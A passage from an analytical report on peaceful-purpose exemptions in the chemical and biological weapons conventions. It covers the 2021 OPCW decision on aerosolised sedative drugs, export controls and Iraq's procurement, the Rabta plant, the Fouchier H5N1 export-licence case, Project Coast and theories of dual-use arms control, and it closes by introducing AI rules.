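85 ÷ (85 + 10) = 89% of the votes cast for or against

85 ÷ 193 members = 44% of the membership

The procedural objection to the decision is serious. A change to the treaty's articles requires a special conference at which no member votes against it, so Russia or China could have blocked an amendment. The sponsors instead called the text an "understanding" of existing words, which needed only a two-thirds majority of those voting. A government that voted against the decision can fairly say that it never agreed to give up this use when it joined. The sponsors answer that the treaty lets the conference decide any question about its application, and that they were only applying the types-and-quantities test to a class of drugs that fails it.

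Opponents could also object to the vague wording, since many ordinary medicines act on the central nervous system and the decision does not define the category. The vagueness does less harm because the decision covers only aerosols, so hospitals can still use these medicines. But that limit also leaves open whether police may deliver them in some other way.

The decision refers to use, but it also affects stockpiles, because a state may hold a toxic chemical only for a permitted purpose. If spraying a drug is not law enforcement, a police force cannot justify keeping a store of it for spraying. The decision also classes munitions designed to release these chemicals as chemical weapons. But a defence laboratory may study the drugs to develop antidotes, so a government that had disguised offensive work as law enforcement could describe it as protective research instead.

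### Adding names or defining a purpose

The members dealt with Novichok by listing it because its use was already clearly illegal. Nobody claimed a lawful reason to poison Skripal, but inspectors lacked a named chemical to look for. Listing the theatre drugs would not have settled the disagreement about them, which was over what police may do. Putting fentanyl on Schedule 1 would also have made trouble for every hospital that uses it, much as listing saxitoxin did for food laboratories.

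The 2019 listing came with declarations, inspections and a consensus that included Russia, but a chemist could avoid it by changing the molecule, and neither of the poisons found in Navalny in 2020 and 2024 was on the list. The 2021 decision covers even drugs that nobody has invented yet, but it added no requirement for declarations or inspections, and the governments it was aimed at did not accept it.

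Kelle concluded that a list can never fully implement a general ban, and proposed that members reaffirm and clarify the general-purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference. That conference ended without an agreed final report. Combining a list with the general criterion might work better than using either alone. Members could, for example, require laboratories to declare work on any agent that is about as toxic as those on Schedule 1 and has no known civilian use, even if it is unlisted. This rule would be harder to evade by altering a molecule, but it would still depend on honest declarations, and governments would resist revealing which new threats their defence laboratories study.

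Milton Leitenberg, who has followed these programmes for decades, doubts that wording is the problem. Russia "does not care about the CWC" or the biological convention and is trying to tear both down, he says in CBRNe World's *The Unravelling of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026). He also points to Russia's use of riot control agents against Ukrainian troops, which the treaty already plainly forbids, so a clearer text would not have helped. In his view, each use that goes unpunished weakens the ban further. The treaty's members have imposed one modest penalty by denying Russia a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. In November 2026 Russia received 46 votes and failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported.

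## Export controls and their exceptions for research

Export controls let a government stop its own companies from selling the chemicals and equipment for a weapons plant before it is built, whereas inspectors usually arrive afterward. Like inspectors, the officials who decide on these sales have difficulty telling civilian from weapons purposes, because most of the goods have civilian uses. They often have little information beyond what the buyer and seller have written on a form.

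### What Iraq bought in the 1980s

Iraq made its chemical weapons mostly with foreign goods. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* counts more than 200 foreign suppliers to Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. Iraq imported about 95 per cent of the precursors for its chemical weapons. West German companies supplied much of the equipment for the main chemical weapons complex, which Iraq called a pesticide establishment. Some suppliers knew what their goods were for, but many did not, and at first there were no international controls to give them a reason to ask.

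In 1984 a UN investigation found that chemical weapons had killed and injured people in the Iran-Iraq War. Several governments then began to require export licences for chemicals that a weapons programme could use. Their rules differed, so a buyer refused by one country could try another. In 1985, at Australia's suggestion, these governments started meeting to align their rules, and became known as the Australia Group. Later in the 1980s they extended the controls to manufacturing equipment and biological items. The group is informal, with no treaty or inspectors. Its members agree on common lists of controlled items, and each government decides on licences under its own law.

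By the late 1980s, the controls had left Iraq short of precursors and equipment for its chemical weapons programme, and its biologists could not buy large fermenters. To get around the controls, Iraq used brokers in other countries, who ordered goods in their own names, had them shipped to one of Iraq's neighbours and sent them on by road. It obtained more than 1,000 tonnes of precursors this way. In one case, a supplier sold several hundred tonnes of a key precursor on the basis of a false end-user certificate, the document in which a buyer states who will use the goods. Iraq's state oil-refining organisation signed contracts for the chemical weapons programme, and the ministries of agriculture, oil and health ordered laboratory equipment for the biologists.

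Iraq also bought more than it needed of some items, in case suppliers later refused to sell. Such stockpiling makes the types-and-quantities test harder to apply to trade, because a suspiciously large order may partly reflect the buyer's fear of export controls.

The biologists got round the controls by taking most of their production equipment from civilian sites in Iraq, as they did for Al Hakam. An official who had approved the sale of a fermenter to a vaccine laboratory would have been right about its purpose at the time. Export controls can delay a weapons programme that has to buy everything new, but they do little to stop it from using equipment already in the country.

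The purchases did leave records abroad, including the growth-medium sales figures that, according to UNMOVIC, helped force Iraq's admission in 1995.

### How a licence works

An export control system starts with a list that defines goods by technical features. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), for example, sorts dual-use goods into numbered categories such as special materials, electronics and computers. An exporter whose product matches an entry has to apply for a licence and say who will receive the product and why. The buyer usually signs an end-user statement promising not to use the goods for weapons or resell them without permission. Officials check these documents against what they know about the buyer, including refusals by other governments. Australia Group members tell one another about refusals and are supposed to consult before approving a sale that another member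 has refused.

Governments make routine trade easier with general licences, which cover certain goods going to certain countries. An exporter using such a licence mainly has to keep records and report on its use, instead of applying for each shipment (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, 2026).

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own transfer rules. According to Rautenbach and Kumar's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a member may sell a Schedule 3 chemical to a country outside the treaty only if that country's government certifies that the chemical is for permitted purposes and will not go to a third country. The certificate must also give the types and quantities of chemicals, their end uses, and the users' names and addresses. Officials can check these details, but Iraq's false certificates show that a certificate offers little protection if nobody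 does.

The OPCW compares what exporting and importing members report, and writes to both when the figures differ. Many differences have mundane causes, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January, or a clerk who confuses units of weight. A mismatch therefore justifies an inquiry but is weak evidence of diversion, unless it is as large as the one UNSCOM found in Iraq.

No list can include every pump and valve that a weapons plant needs. Many governments therefore have catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows the goods are for a weapons programme or the authorities have warned it that they are. Under EU law, an exporter who knows of such a purpose must tell the authorities, who decide whether the export needs a licence. Catch-all controls apply the idea behind the general-purpose criterion to trade, because they cover any item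 intended for a weapon.

Catch-all controls depend on what the exporter knows, so a company that asks no questions has less to report, and a prosecutor will have trouble proving that it knew anything. Governments try to limit this advantage by telling exporters what should make them suspicious. Official guidance for research organisations on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has sections on unlisted goods and on "red flags".

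### The "pharmaceutical" plant at Rabta

Germany tightened its export laws after a scandal over unlisted and mislabelled goods. In the 1980s Libya built a chemical plant at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, and said it would make medicines. A West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, organised much of the supply. It presented the project as a drug factory in Hong Kong called Pharma 150, and a state-owned German engineering firm drew up plans on that understanding. The false description hid both the destination and the product, so officials who might have questioned a sale to Libya had no reason to examine it closely.

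In 1988, American officials publicly accused Libya of building a chemical weapons plant. The West German government first said it had no proof that German companies were involved, but in February 1989 it told parliament that its intelligence service had been sending warnings for years. Libya offered to let outsiders inspect the plant once. American officials replied that the staff could clean it up beforehand. In 1990, a German court sentenced the head of Imhausen-Chemie to five years in prison.

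A catch-all rule would mainly have helped the government, since Imhausen's director would still have been dishonest. Officials who had intelligence about Rabta could have told the subcontractors and required a licence even for ordinary pipes. Germany adopted such rules after the affair, and the United States and the EU also adopted catch-all controls in the 1990s.

Libya gave up its chemical weapons programme in 2003 and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next year. It declared more than 20 tonnes of mustard gas and named Rabta as a former weapons plant. It then asked to convert the plant to make medicines, and the treaty's members changed a rule on deadlines to allow this. Libya had lied when it originally described Rabta as a drug factory, but that was a technically reasonable use for the site. An official who saw only the equipment orders would probably have found it hard to tell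 whether they were for medicines or weapons.

### Two exceptions for research

Export controls also cover know-how. Under the EU rules, "technology" means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, and emailing it abroad counts as an export. The Australia Group decided in 2002 to control such transfers. Without exceptions, a microbiologist might need a licence to answer a foreign colleague's question.

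President Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-189, in September 1985, when US officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. The directive said that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify work if national security required secrecy. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily published and shared. It excluded industrial development and research that companies kept secret.

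The EU regulation has separate exceptions for basic scientific research and for information in the public domain. Charatsis quotes both in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. Basic scientific research is work "undertaken principally to acquire new knowledge of the fundamental principles of phenomena" and not primarily directed at a practical aim. Information is in the public domain if it has already been made available without restrictions on passing it on. Charatsis traces the first definition to an OECD manual for measuring research spending. Borderline cases are tolerable in statistics, but a scientist facing prosecution needs to know whether the work is exempt.

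The American and European exceptions use different tests, though they sound alike. American officials ask mainly whether scientists would normally publish the work, so applied research can qualify. European officials ask about the research's aim, so a scientist who plans to publish an applied study may still need a licence.

Under American export controls, removing dangerous details from a paper could stop health officials abroad from getting them privately. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, an article on the laboratory synthesis of horsepox virus, points out that research becomes subject to these controls if scientists do not publish it openly. They may then need a licence even to discuss it with foreigners.

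### A licence to publish a paper on bird flu

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, tested the European exceptions without meaning to. In September 2011 he told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Few people were known to have caught H5N1, nearly all of them from birds, but more than half of them had died. Fouchier wanted to know whether the virus could become a pandemic threat by itself. Critics feared that another laboratory might release such a virus by accident, or that somebody might copy the work for an attack.

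The US government, which had funded the research, asked an advisory board for its opinion. The board had no legal power over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In December 2011 it recommended leaving out some details. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting disagreed in February 2012 and called for full publication. In March the board reviewed a revised paper and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing it.

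Dutch officials also wanted a say, and they saw an export licence as their only legal instrument, according to a Dutch presentation published by UNODA (2021). Because H5N1 was on the EU control list and *Science* is an American journal, the government treated sending the manuscript to *Science* as an export of controlled technology. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, calls this the first time anyone in Europe had needed an export licence to submit a paper to an international journal. The maximum penalty for submitting it without a licence was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

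Fouchier said he would never apply for an export licence. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said, as quoted in *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, a report by CIDRAP, an American infectious-disease centre. Henk Bleker, the junior minister responsible, told the Dutch lower house that there was no ban on publication. A licence requirement is not a ban, but Fouchier could not lawfully send his H5N1 paper to *Science* until Bleker agreed.

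Fouchier gave in and applied for an export licence under protest on 24 April 2012. Bleker granted it three days later. His letter, printed as the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), cites the American board's favourable advice. *Science* published the paper in June. The medical centre then went to court to seek a ruling that the government had no right to require a licence.

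### What the court decided in 2013

The district court in Haarlem ruled for the government in September 2013. Charatsis sets out the arguments from the judgment.

| Exception | Fouchier | Government | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | The aim was to understand how flu viruses come to spread through the air | The overall aim might be general, but the individual experiments had practical objectives | Making the virus spread between mammals was a practical goal |
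| Public domain | Other scientists had already published the methods | Known methods had produced new results, as the journals' interest showed | The team's choices had led to entirely new outcomes |

The judges also said that officials should read the exceptions narrowly, because the regulation's main purpose was to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Enemark adds that the judges would not let researchers decide for themselves whether their work was basic. They accepted that licensing could delay publication and restrict access to findings, but thought security mattered more. Fouchier's side had argued that no other EU country would have required a licence, but the court dismissed this argument as hypothetical.

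Fouchier had weakened his claim that the work was basic research by also saying that it would help with surveillance, vaccines and drugs. Funders like to hear about practical benefits, but claiming them makes it harder for a scientist to deny a practical aim later. The court's reasoning is still open to criticism. The team made the virus airborne to answer a scientific question, and many experiments in basic biology involve making something happen. If each such step counts as a practical goal, little laboratory work will qualify as basic research.

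On the other hand, Fouchier's motive did not affect what a reader could do with the paper. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a peaceful purpose can justify holding a virus because the holder controls what happens to it, but an author has no such control over a published method. The court had good reason to distrust a test based on the scientist's aims, although the regulation contains that test.

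The public-domain exception was of limited use to him because it covers only findings that have already been published. It cannot cover the first publication of a new finding, and journals such as *Science* accept papers because their findings are new.

### What the appeal left undecided

In mid-2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled the 2013 judgment without deciding whether the work was basic research. The judges said Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it without conditions, so he had suffered no damage for a court to remedy. In their view, the lower court should not have heard the case.

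That removed the only ruling on the exceptions without replacing it. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist on research and security, wrote in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that most people assumed the 2011 rules still applied. He said a scientist who wanted a ruling would have to go to court either before asking for a licence or after being refused one. Either could delay a paper for years, so a career-minded scientist would probably just apply. The government considered its approach vindicated, and in the 2015–16 parliamentary session it told the Tweede Kamer that researchers must check whether they need a licence before publishing.

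Neither court said whether the rule covers a Dutch journal that foreigners can read online. Van der Bruggen also thought it would be slightly ridiculous to need a licence for a conference talk or an email. Charatsis asks who the exporter is when an author sends a paper to an editor, who sends it to reviewers in other countries. The end user is even harder to identify. An official can ask who will use a fermenter, but anyone may read a published paper.

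European virologists estimated that Dutch scientists publish about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens. An office could read that many, about two a week, and most would presumably be harmless. But every author would have to wait for the review, and the officials would need to know enough virology to recognise the rare dangerous paper.

Enemark proposes government permits for targeted export, which would let an author send the full findings to named scientists and health officials. This suits export law better than publication does, because the licence would name specific end users. It would also give governments an option between censorship and full publication. But any recipient could leak the paper, and Enemark concedes that authors' careers would probably benefit less than from ordinary publication. Someone would also have to choose the recipients, and scientists in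 excluded countries would have reason to complain.

### New items, and old problems with lists

Control lists need frequent updating, especially in biology. In 2020 it was unclear how the existing entries applied to the virus that causes COVID-19. *COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, and Export Controls* (Millett and Rutten, 2020) attributes this to the way lists identify pathogens by their classification and genes, and suggests alternatives based on genetic sequence, disease or function. A list based on function would be harder to evade with a small genetic change, but exporters would find it harder to tell whether an item was on it.

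Most recent additions to the control lists have been equipment. In January 2025 the United States began controlling exports of certain advanced cell-analysis and protein-analysis instruments, partly because they produce data that developers could use to train AI tools for biology. In September 2025 the European Commission added peptide synthesisers, which drug researchers use to build short protein chains, to the EU list. Both kinds of equipment are common in medical research, so licensing officers again have to base their decisions more on the customer than on the equipment.

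Smith and colleagues reported in March 2026 that exports of controlled software and technology were making up a growing share of licensing work. CFG's *Double-edged tech* notes that the EU and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a wider export-control group, have a separate public-domain rule for software, which exempts programs "generally available to the public". This rule matters for downloadable AI models.

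### The quarrel over peaceful trade

Many developing countries, with Iran among the most persistent, say that export controls break the promises of peaceful exchange in Article X of the biological convention and Article XI of the chemical one. They argue that they gave up these weapons in return for access to civilian technology, and that the Australia Group, which they did not choose, then decided which of them could have it. A refused buyer may never see the evidence and has no international body to appeal to. The number of refusals may also understate the damage, because some companies will not bother to apply for a licence to sell to a country that officials distrust.

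Supplier governments reply that the biological convention requires controls. In *Article III*, Pearson (1998) quotes the duty not to transfer banned items "to any recipient whatsoever" or to help any state acquire them. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, goes further by obliging every country to have effective export controls. The suppliers add that they refuse few applications and that licences make companies more willing to trade, because firms fear being implicated in a weapons programme, as Imhausen-Chemie was.

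This reply justifies having controls, but it doesn't show that a self-selected group should write the lists. The critics have to explain why a treaty member should get equipment automatically. Membership is weak evidence of a peaceful purpose, as the Soviet programme showed.

The complaint is stronger under the chemical convention, whose members accept inspections. In August 1992 Australia, speaking for the group, told the negotiators that the group's members would review their controls with the aim of removing them for countries that fully complied with the convention. The group's members have kept the controls. They can say that compliance remains in doubt in some countries, and Syria's false declaration after 2013 supports that argument. But a country that has opened its plants to inspectors for decades may reasonably ask what else it has to do. Article XI does not settle the dispute,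 because the two sides disagree about which restrictions are incompatible with the treaty.

Pearson looked to the trade in hazardous chemicals for a compromise. Under a scheme called prior informed consent, an exporting country tells the importing government about a chemical it has banned or severely restricted at home, and the importing government decides whether to accept it. By February 1998, 152 countries were taking part. Developing countries evidently will accept trade controls that let them decide. The scheme is harder to copy for weapons because the importing government may itself be hiding the purpose of an import, as Iraq's was.

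Rich countries also depend on the countries they restrict for virus samples. The H5N1 samples that laboratories study come largely from developing countries, which agreed in a 2011 framework to provide them in return for a share of the benefits. Enemark notes that the head of the US National Institutes of Health opposed cutting the methods out of Fouchier's paper partly because the countries that supplied the virus might stop sending samples if they could not read what scientists had learned from it.

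## Were the exemptions to blame?

The table compares eight cases in which a government could explain suspect work as a permitted activity. One is Project Coast, apartheid South Africa's secret chemical and biological weapons programme.

| Case | Permitted activity | Who could inspect | What exposed the work | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | Making vaccines and antibiotics | Nobody until the invited visits of 1991 | A defector | Russian admission in 1992; army laboratories stayed closed |
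| Al Hakam, Iraq | Making animal feed and insecticide | UN inspectors, anywhere, from 1991 | Purchase records, then a defector | Admission in 1995, demolition in 1996 |
| Rabta, Libya | Making medicines | Nobody | Foreign intelligence | German supplier jailed; Libya gave up the programme in 2003 |
| Project Coast, South Africa | Private laboratory research | Nobody | Journalists, fraud investigators and a drugs arrest | Public hearings in 1998; project leader acquitted in 2002 |
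| Secret biodefence projects, United States | Protection against attack | Nobody | A newspaper | No ruling on whether they were legal |
| State research centre, Syria | Civilian science | OPCW, from 2013 | Victims of attacks, then a change of government | Vote suspended in 2021; hidden munitions found in 2026 |
| Novichok, Russia | Pesticide research, by some accounts | OPCW, routinely only at declared sites | A whistleblower, then poisoning victims | Agents added to the treaty's lists in 2019; sanctions |
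| Theatre siege drugs, Russia | Law enforcement | OPCW, but not routinely | Deaths among the hostages | Treaty members rejected such aerosols in 2021 |

Routine inspection exposed none of the eight cases. Insiders revealed Biopreparat and Novichok, and victims provided evidence in Syria and in both Russian cases. Purchase records were decisive only in Iraq, where UN inspectors had the power to demand an explanation for the purchases.

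The table is a poor test of routine inspection, though. In four of the cases nobody had a right to inspect anything, and a government that dropped a weapons plan because it expected inspectors would not appear in the table. The table is also weak evidence against the exemptions, because every member of the two conventions has them and only a few have faced a serious accusation. Something else must explain why those few cheated and why it took so long to catch them.

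### Project Coast

South Africa ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, and its defence minister approved Project Coast in 1981. Wouter Basson, the army doctor who ran it, had travelled abroad that year to study other countries' programmes. He reported that those countries did their offensive research in civilian front companies. *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (Gould and Folb, 2000) notes that he was wrong about the West, but South Africa copied the supposed model. Soviet officials had held a similar belief about the Americans.

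Delta G Scientific worked on chemicals and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories on biology. Both looked like private firms but depended on military contracts. As companies, they could buy materials that an army unit could not and recruit scientists who would not have worked for army pay. Roodeplaat did commercial projects, which its staff called "soft", alongside "hard" projects for the military.

An inspector would have learned a great deal from a list of the hard projects. Schalk van Rensburg, who had worked at Roodeplaat, later went through one with 163 entries. By his count, 66 per cent concerned potentially lethal toxins, and only 6 per cent of those dealt with treatment or neutralising agents.

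163 × 66% = 108 toxin projects

108 × 6% = about 6 projects on treatment

A laboratory working on protection would presumably have had a very different balance. Measuring the programme's stocks of poison would have revealed less, because the poisons were mainly for murdering individual opponents of the government, which takes only small amounts. The purpose of its tear gas was easier to judge, because a state arms company loaded it into 1,373 artillery shells for a gun with a range of up to 40 kilometres, which is hard to justify as police use.

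No outsider had the right to ask for the project list, and supervision inside the government was also weak. The committee in charge met about once a year, mostly to discuss the budget. *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002) describes how the secret came out. Journalists had reported on the programme and the sale of its companies, and fraud investigators began work in 1992. In January 1997 police arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing ecstasy, then found trunks of project documents at an associate's home. In 1998 South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era crimes, questioned the scientists in public.

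The exemption let a private laboratory keep dangerous microbes without seeming unusual. But South Africa never had to cite it to allay a foreign government's suspicions, as the Soviets did with visitors to their institutes. Project Coast lasted mainly because nobody outside a small circle could examine it.

### Two properties of a technology

Peaceful uses do not always prevent arms control. Ships, rockets and nuclear reactors all have peaceful uses, and governments have limited the military versions of each. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties of a technology to try to explain why peaceful uses prevent arms control in some cases but not others.

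They call one property distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. They judge this by the technology's physical features, how people develop it, how armed forces deploy it and how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. When distinguishability is low, a treaty needs closer inspection. The other property is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and its cost. When integration is high, an inspector checking one thing may learn secrets about many others.

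The two properties combine in four ways. The numbers in the table count episodes in their data.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (2), such as long-range missiles after 1970 | Limits possible if inspections are restricted or unnecessary (16), such as warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Limits possible with intrusive inspections (6), such as nuclear material and chemical weapons | "Dead zone" where agreements usually fail (5), such as drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology |

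The data cover 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Technologies whose scores changed over time count more than once, which brings the total to 29 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as engines and semiconductors. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone and seemed to confirm the theory, but governments had little reason to limit them anyway.

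Their best evidence comes from technologies that changed groups. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections, but the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

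Civilian spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to tell from weapons. In the 1960s American intelligence was confident it could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without setting up inspections. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite to repair it or to wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In one round, the Soviets asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon.

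### Why biology and chemistry ended up apart

The theory is less convincing on the two conventions. Vaynman and Volpe give modern biotechnology and chemical technology the same scores. They rate both as having few military uses and many civilian ones, with military and civilian uses hard to tell apart. Yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical weapons in the group where inspections can work.

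The researchers attribute the difference to how much companies had to lose. National regulators already inspected chemical plants in many countries, and by the 1990s the industry's processes were mature enough that an inspector would learn little that a competitor could use. Chemical companies helped negotiators design protection for trade secrets. Biotechnology companies had new discoveries to protect and fought inspections. This explanation fits both sets of talks, but it does not come from the scores. The researchers could say which outcome the theory predicted only after studying the negotiations to decide whether military or commercial worries had prevailed.

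Other coding choices also affect the result. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that armies use industrial chemicals in explosives, fuel and much else, but they score military integration by chemical weapons alone, which only specialised units handled. If they had counted the other uses, chemistry would have scored high on both kinds of integration and belonged in the dead zone, where it would have been a clear exception. Their codebook doesn't assign fixed weights to the four signs of distinguishability, so another researcher might score some cases differently.

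Their dates are also a problem for the theory. They treat biotechnology from 1953 to 2020 as one period of wide civilian use, but they also say that those uses multiplied after scientists began engineering genes in 1973, when negotiators had already finished the biological convention. The theory predicts a treaty with intrusive inspections if biology still had few civilian uses in 1971, and no treaty if it already had many. The convention fits neither prediction, because it is a treaty without intrusive inspections.

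Vaynman and Volpe rate the biological case as only "moderate" support for their theory. They suggest that the United States accepted an unverified ban because it saw little military value in germ weapons and assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. That account is plausible, but it explains the ban by a mistaken judgment about Soviet intentions rather than by the properties of fermenters. Because only five episodes fall in the dead zone, one such exception matters to the theory.

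The theory explains the protocol talks of the 1990s better. Mahley's two main complaints were the difficulty of telling lawful work from weapons work and the risk of exposing secrets, which are almost exactly the two problems the theory predicts.

### The price of openness

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models the conflict between checking and secrecy mathematically. One state may arm secretly while a rival watches. In each period, the secret effort succeeds with probability λ, after which everyone knows about it. If it has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ.

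Chance of exposure = λ + τ(1 − λ)

Suppose, as an invented example, that λ is 10 per cent and the rival detects 50 per cent of unfinished efforts. The chance of exposure is then 55 per cent. If a convincing civilian explanation cuts the detection rate to 10 per cent, the chance of exposure falls to 19 per cent.

10% + (50% × 90%) = 55%

10% + (10% × 90%) = 19%

A deal can deter cheating only if the likely punishment outweighs the temptation. In simplified notation, the condition is:

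δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the benefit of the deal, which a cheat loses if exposed, G is what the cheat would gain from the new weapons, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. A good cover story lowers τ, which makes the condition harder to meet.

Inspections raise τ again. The model implies that if they revealed only cheating, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation. In practice, inspectors also see things that would help an attacker, so an agreement with inspections works only if the inspected state can safely give enough access to deter cheating. A closed government with many secrets near the suspect site can safely give less access than an open one.

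Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq obstructed visits mostly at presidential palaces and at the offices of an agency that both hid weapons work and guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, so he had reason to fear visits even when there were no weapons to find. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons. Neither the obstruction nor the American reading of it depended on a claim to be making animal feed.

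Politics and intelligence also matter more in the model than in the theory of distinguishability. Two articles co-written by Jane Vaynman explain the missile limits of the 1970s differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe say that satellites had little to do with the limits and that the missiles had become easier to recognise. The two causes could easily have worked together, which shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one property of a technology in a handful of historical cases.

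### Explanations that do not depend on the exemptions

The simplest rival explanation is that the biological convention had no inspectors. Both conventions exempt peaceful work, but only the chemical one provides for inspections of it, so the exemption alone cannot explain the difference between them. The two explanations overlap, however, because the wide range of lawful biological work was one of the main arguments against creating an inspectorate. Inspectors were not enough either, since a team with sweeping powers cleared Al Hakam in 1994, and OPCW inspectors who visited Syrian laboratories missed bombs stored elsewhere.

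Soviet politics probably mattered more than biology to the original decision. In the early 1970s, the Soviet Union resisted foreign inspectors for every kind of weapon. In 1987 it accepted mandatory inspections for a chemical weapons ban, although civilian chemical plants were no easier to tell apart from military ones than before. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology the same scores from 1850 to 2020, so a change in the technology cannot explain why the Soviet Union changed its mind. They claim only that technology makes some agreements harder.

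*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, an Uppsala University study by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, finds a similar pattern across 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. The study attributes the earlier success to mutual trust at a time when both sides felt vulnerable, and weapons did not suddenly become harder to inspect in 2000. But negotiators may have dealt with the easy subjects first, and the count does not separate those from the hard ones. Vaynman's new book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), also turns to politics. It argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can help rivals reach agreement.

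Some leaders were also determined to cheat. The Soviet leadership ordered its new programme before signing the convention, and no definition of peaceful purposes would have changed its mind. Syria hid munitions that had no civilian explanation, so governments can still cheat in secret without a cover story. But civilian cover made cheating easier. Biopreparat could recruit openly, and Project Coast could buy abroad as an ordinary company. Without those advantages, both programmes would probably have been smaller or easier to notice, even with equally determined leaders.

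Protection by powerful states explains more about what happened after violations were exposed than the exemptions do. The Soviet veto in the Security Council, Russia's support for Syria and Western worries about weakening Gorbachev all softened the response. No government in these cases held back because it believed the work was for vaccines or civilian science.

A related explanation is that states are reluctant to accuse each other. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American policy institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington "typically is loath to call out" cheating because it wants to protect the negotiating process. No challenge inspection has taken place in 28 years, which fits this view. But American officials have made many public accusations, as they did over Sverdlovsk and Rabta and against the six countries Bolton named in 2001. They seem more reluctant to start a formal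 procedure that could reveal their sources or end without proof.

The exemptions therefore mattered most while a programme was still hidden. They probably allowed Biopreparat and Al Hakam to operate for years longer, since outsiders saw suspicious buildings but could not refute the official explanation. They mattered much less in Syria, and hardly at all after an assassin used Novichok in Salisbury.

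### A ban without exemptions

Governments would very likely have refused to sign a treaty that allowed no peaceful work, because it would have shut down most vaccine makers and much of the chemical industry.

Even governments that could dictate terms have not gone that far. After the First World War the victors forbade Germany to make most weapons and sent inspectors into its industry, which had some 7,000 factories. Vaynman and Volpe recount that the inspectors often could not tell general machinery from machines meant for war production. One company disguised its artillery production as railway work. The Allies still left much of the machinery in place. Germany argued that it needed its factories to pay reparations, so a total ban would have cost the victors money too.

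A narrower exemption was more realistic. The negotiators could have left out the word "protective" and allowed only medical and other civilian work. That might have made military laboratories such as the one in Sverdlovsk harder to justify. But the American government had just limited its own programme to defence, and it was very unlikely to sign a treaty that ended the defensive work too. The Soviet Union could also still have blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on bad meat, because no outsider could go there and check.

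That change would not have exposed Biopreparat either, because it could no longer have used biodefence as a cover story but could still have used civilian research. A satellite photograph of the Berdsk plant would have proved a breach only under a ban on all large-scale work with microbes, and under that ban any antibiotics factory in Britain or the United States would also have been a breach.

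## What AI laws and treaty proposals exempt

The biological and chemical weapons conventions each contain both a ban and an exemption for peaceful purposes. The main AI rules are split between military and mostly civilian texts. The talks on autonomous weapons and a 2023 declaration on military AI cover armed forces and do not restrict civilian development. The European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty cover mostly civilian AI and exclude defence.

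Any AI rule needs a test for which systems it covers. The test can be a system's purpose, who uses it, the amount of computation used to train it, or its demonstrated capabilities. The biological and chemical conventions classify materials by purpose and use quantity as a check. All four tests appear in AI rules, and some rules combine them.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon picks and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments discuss such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

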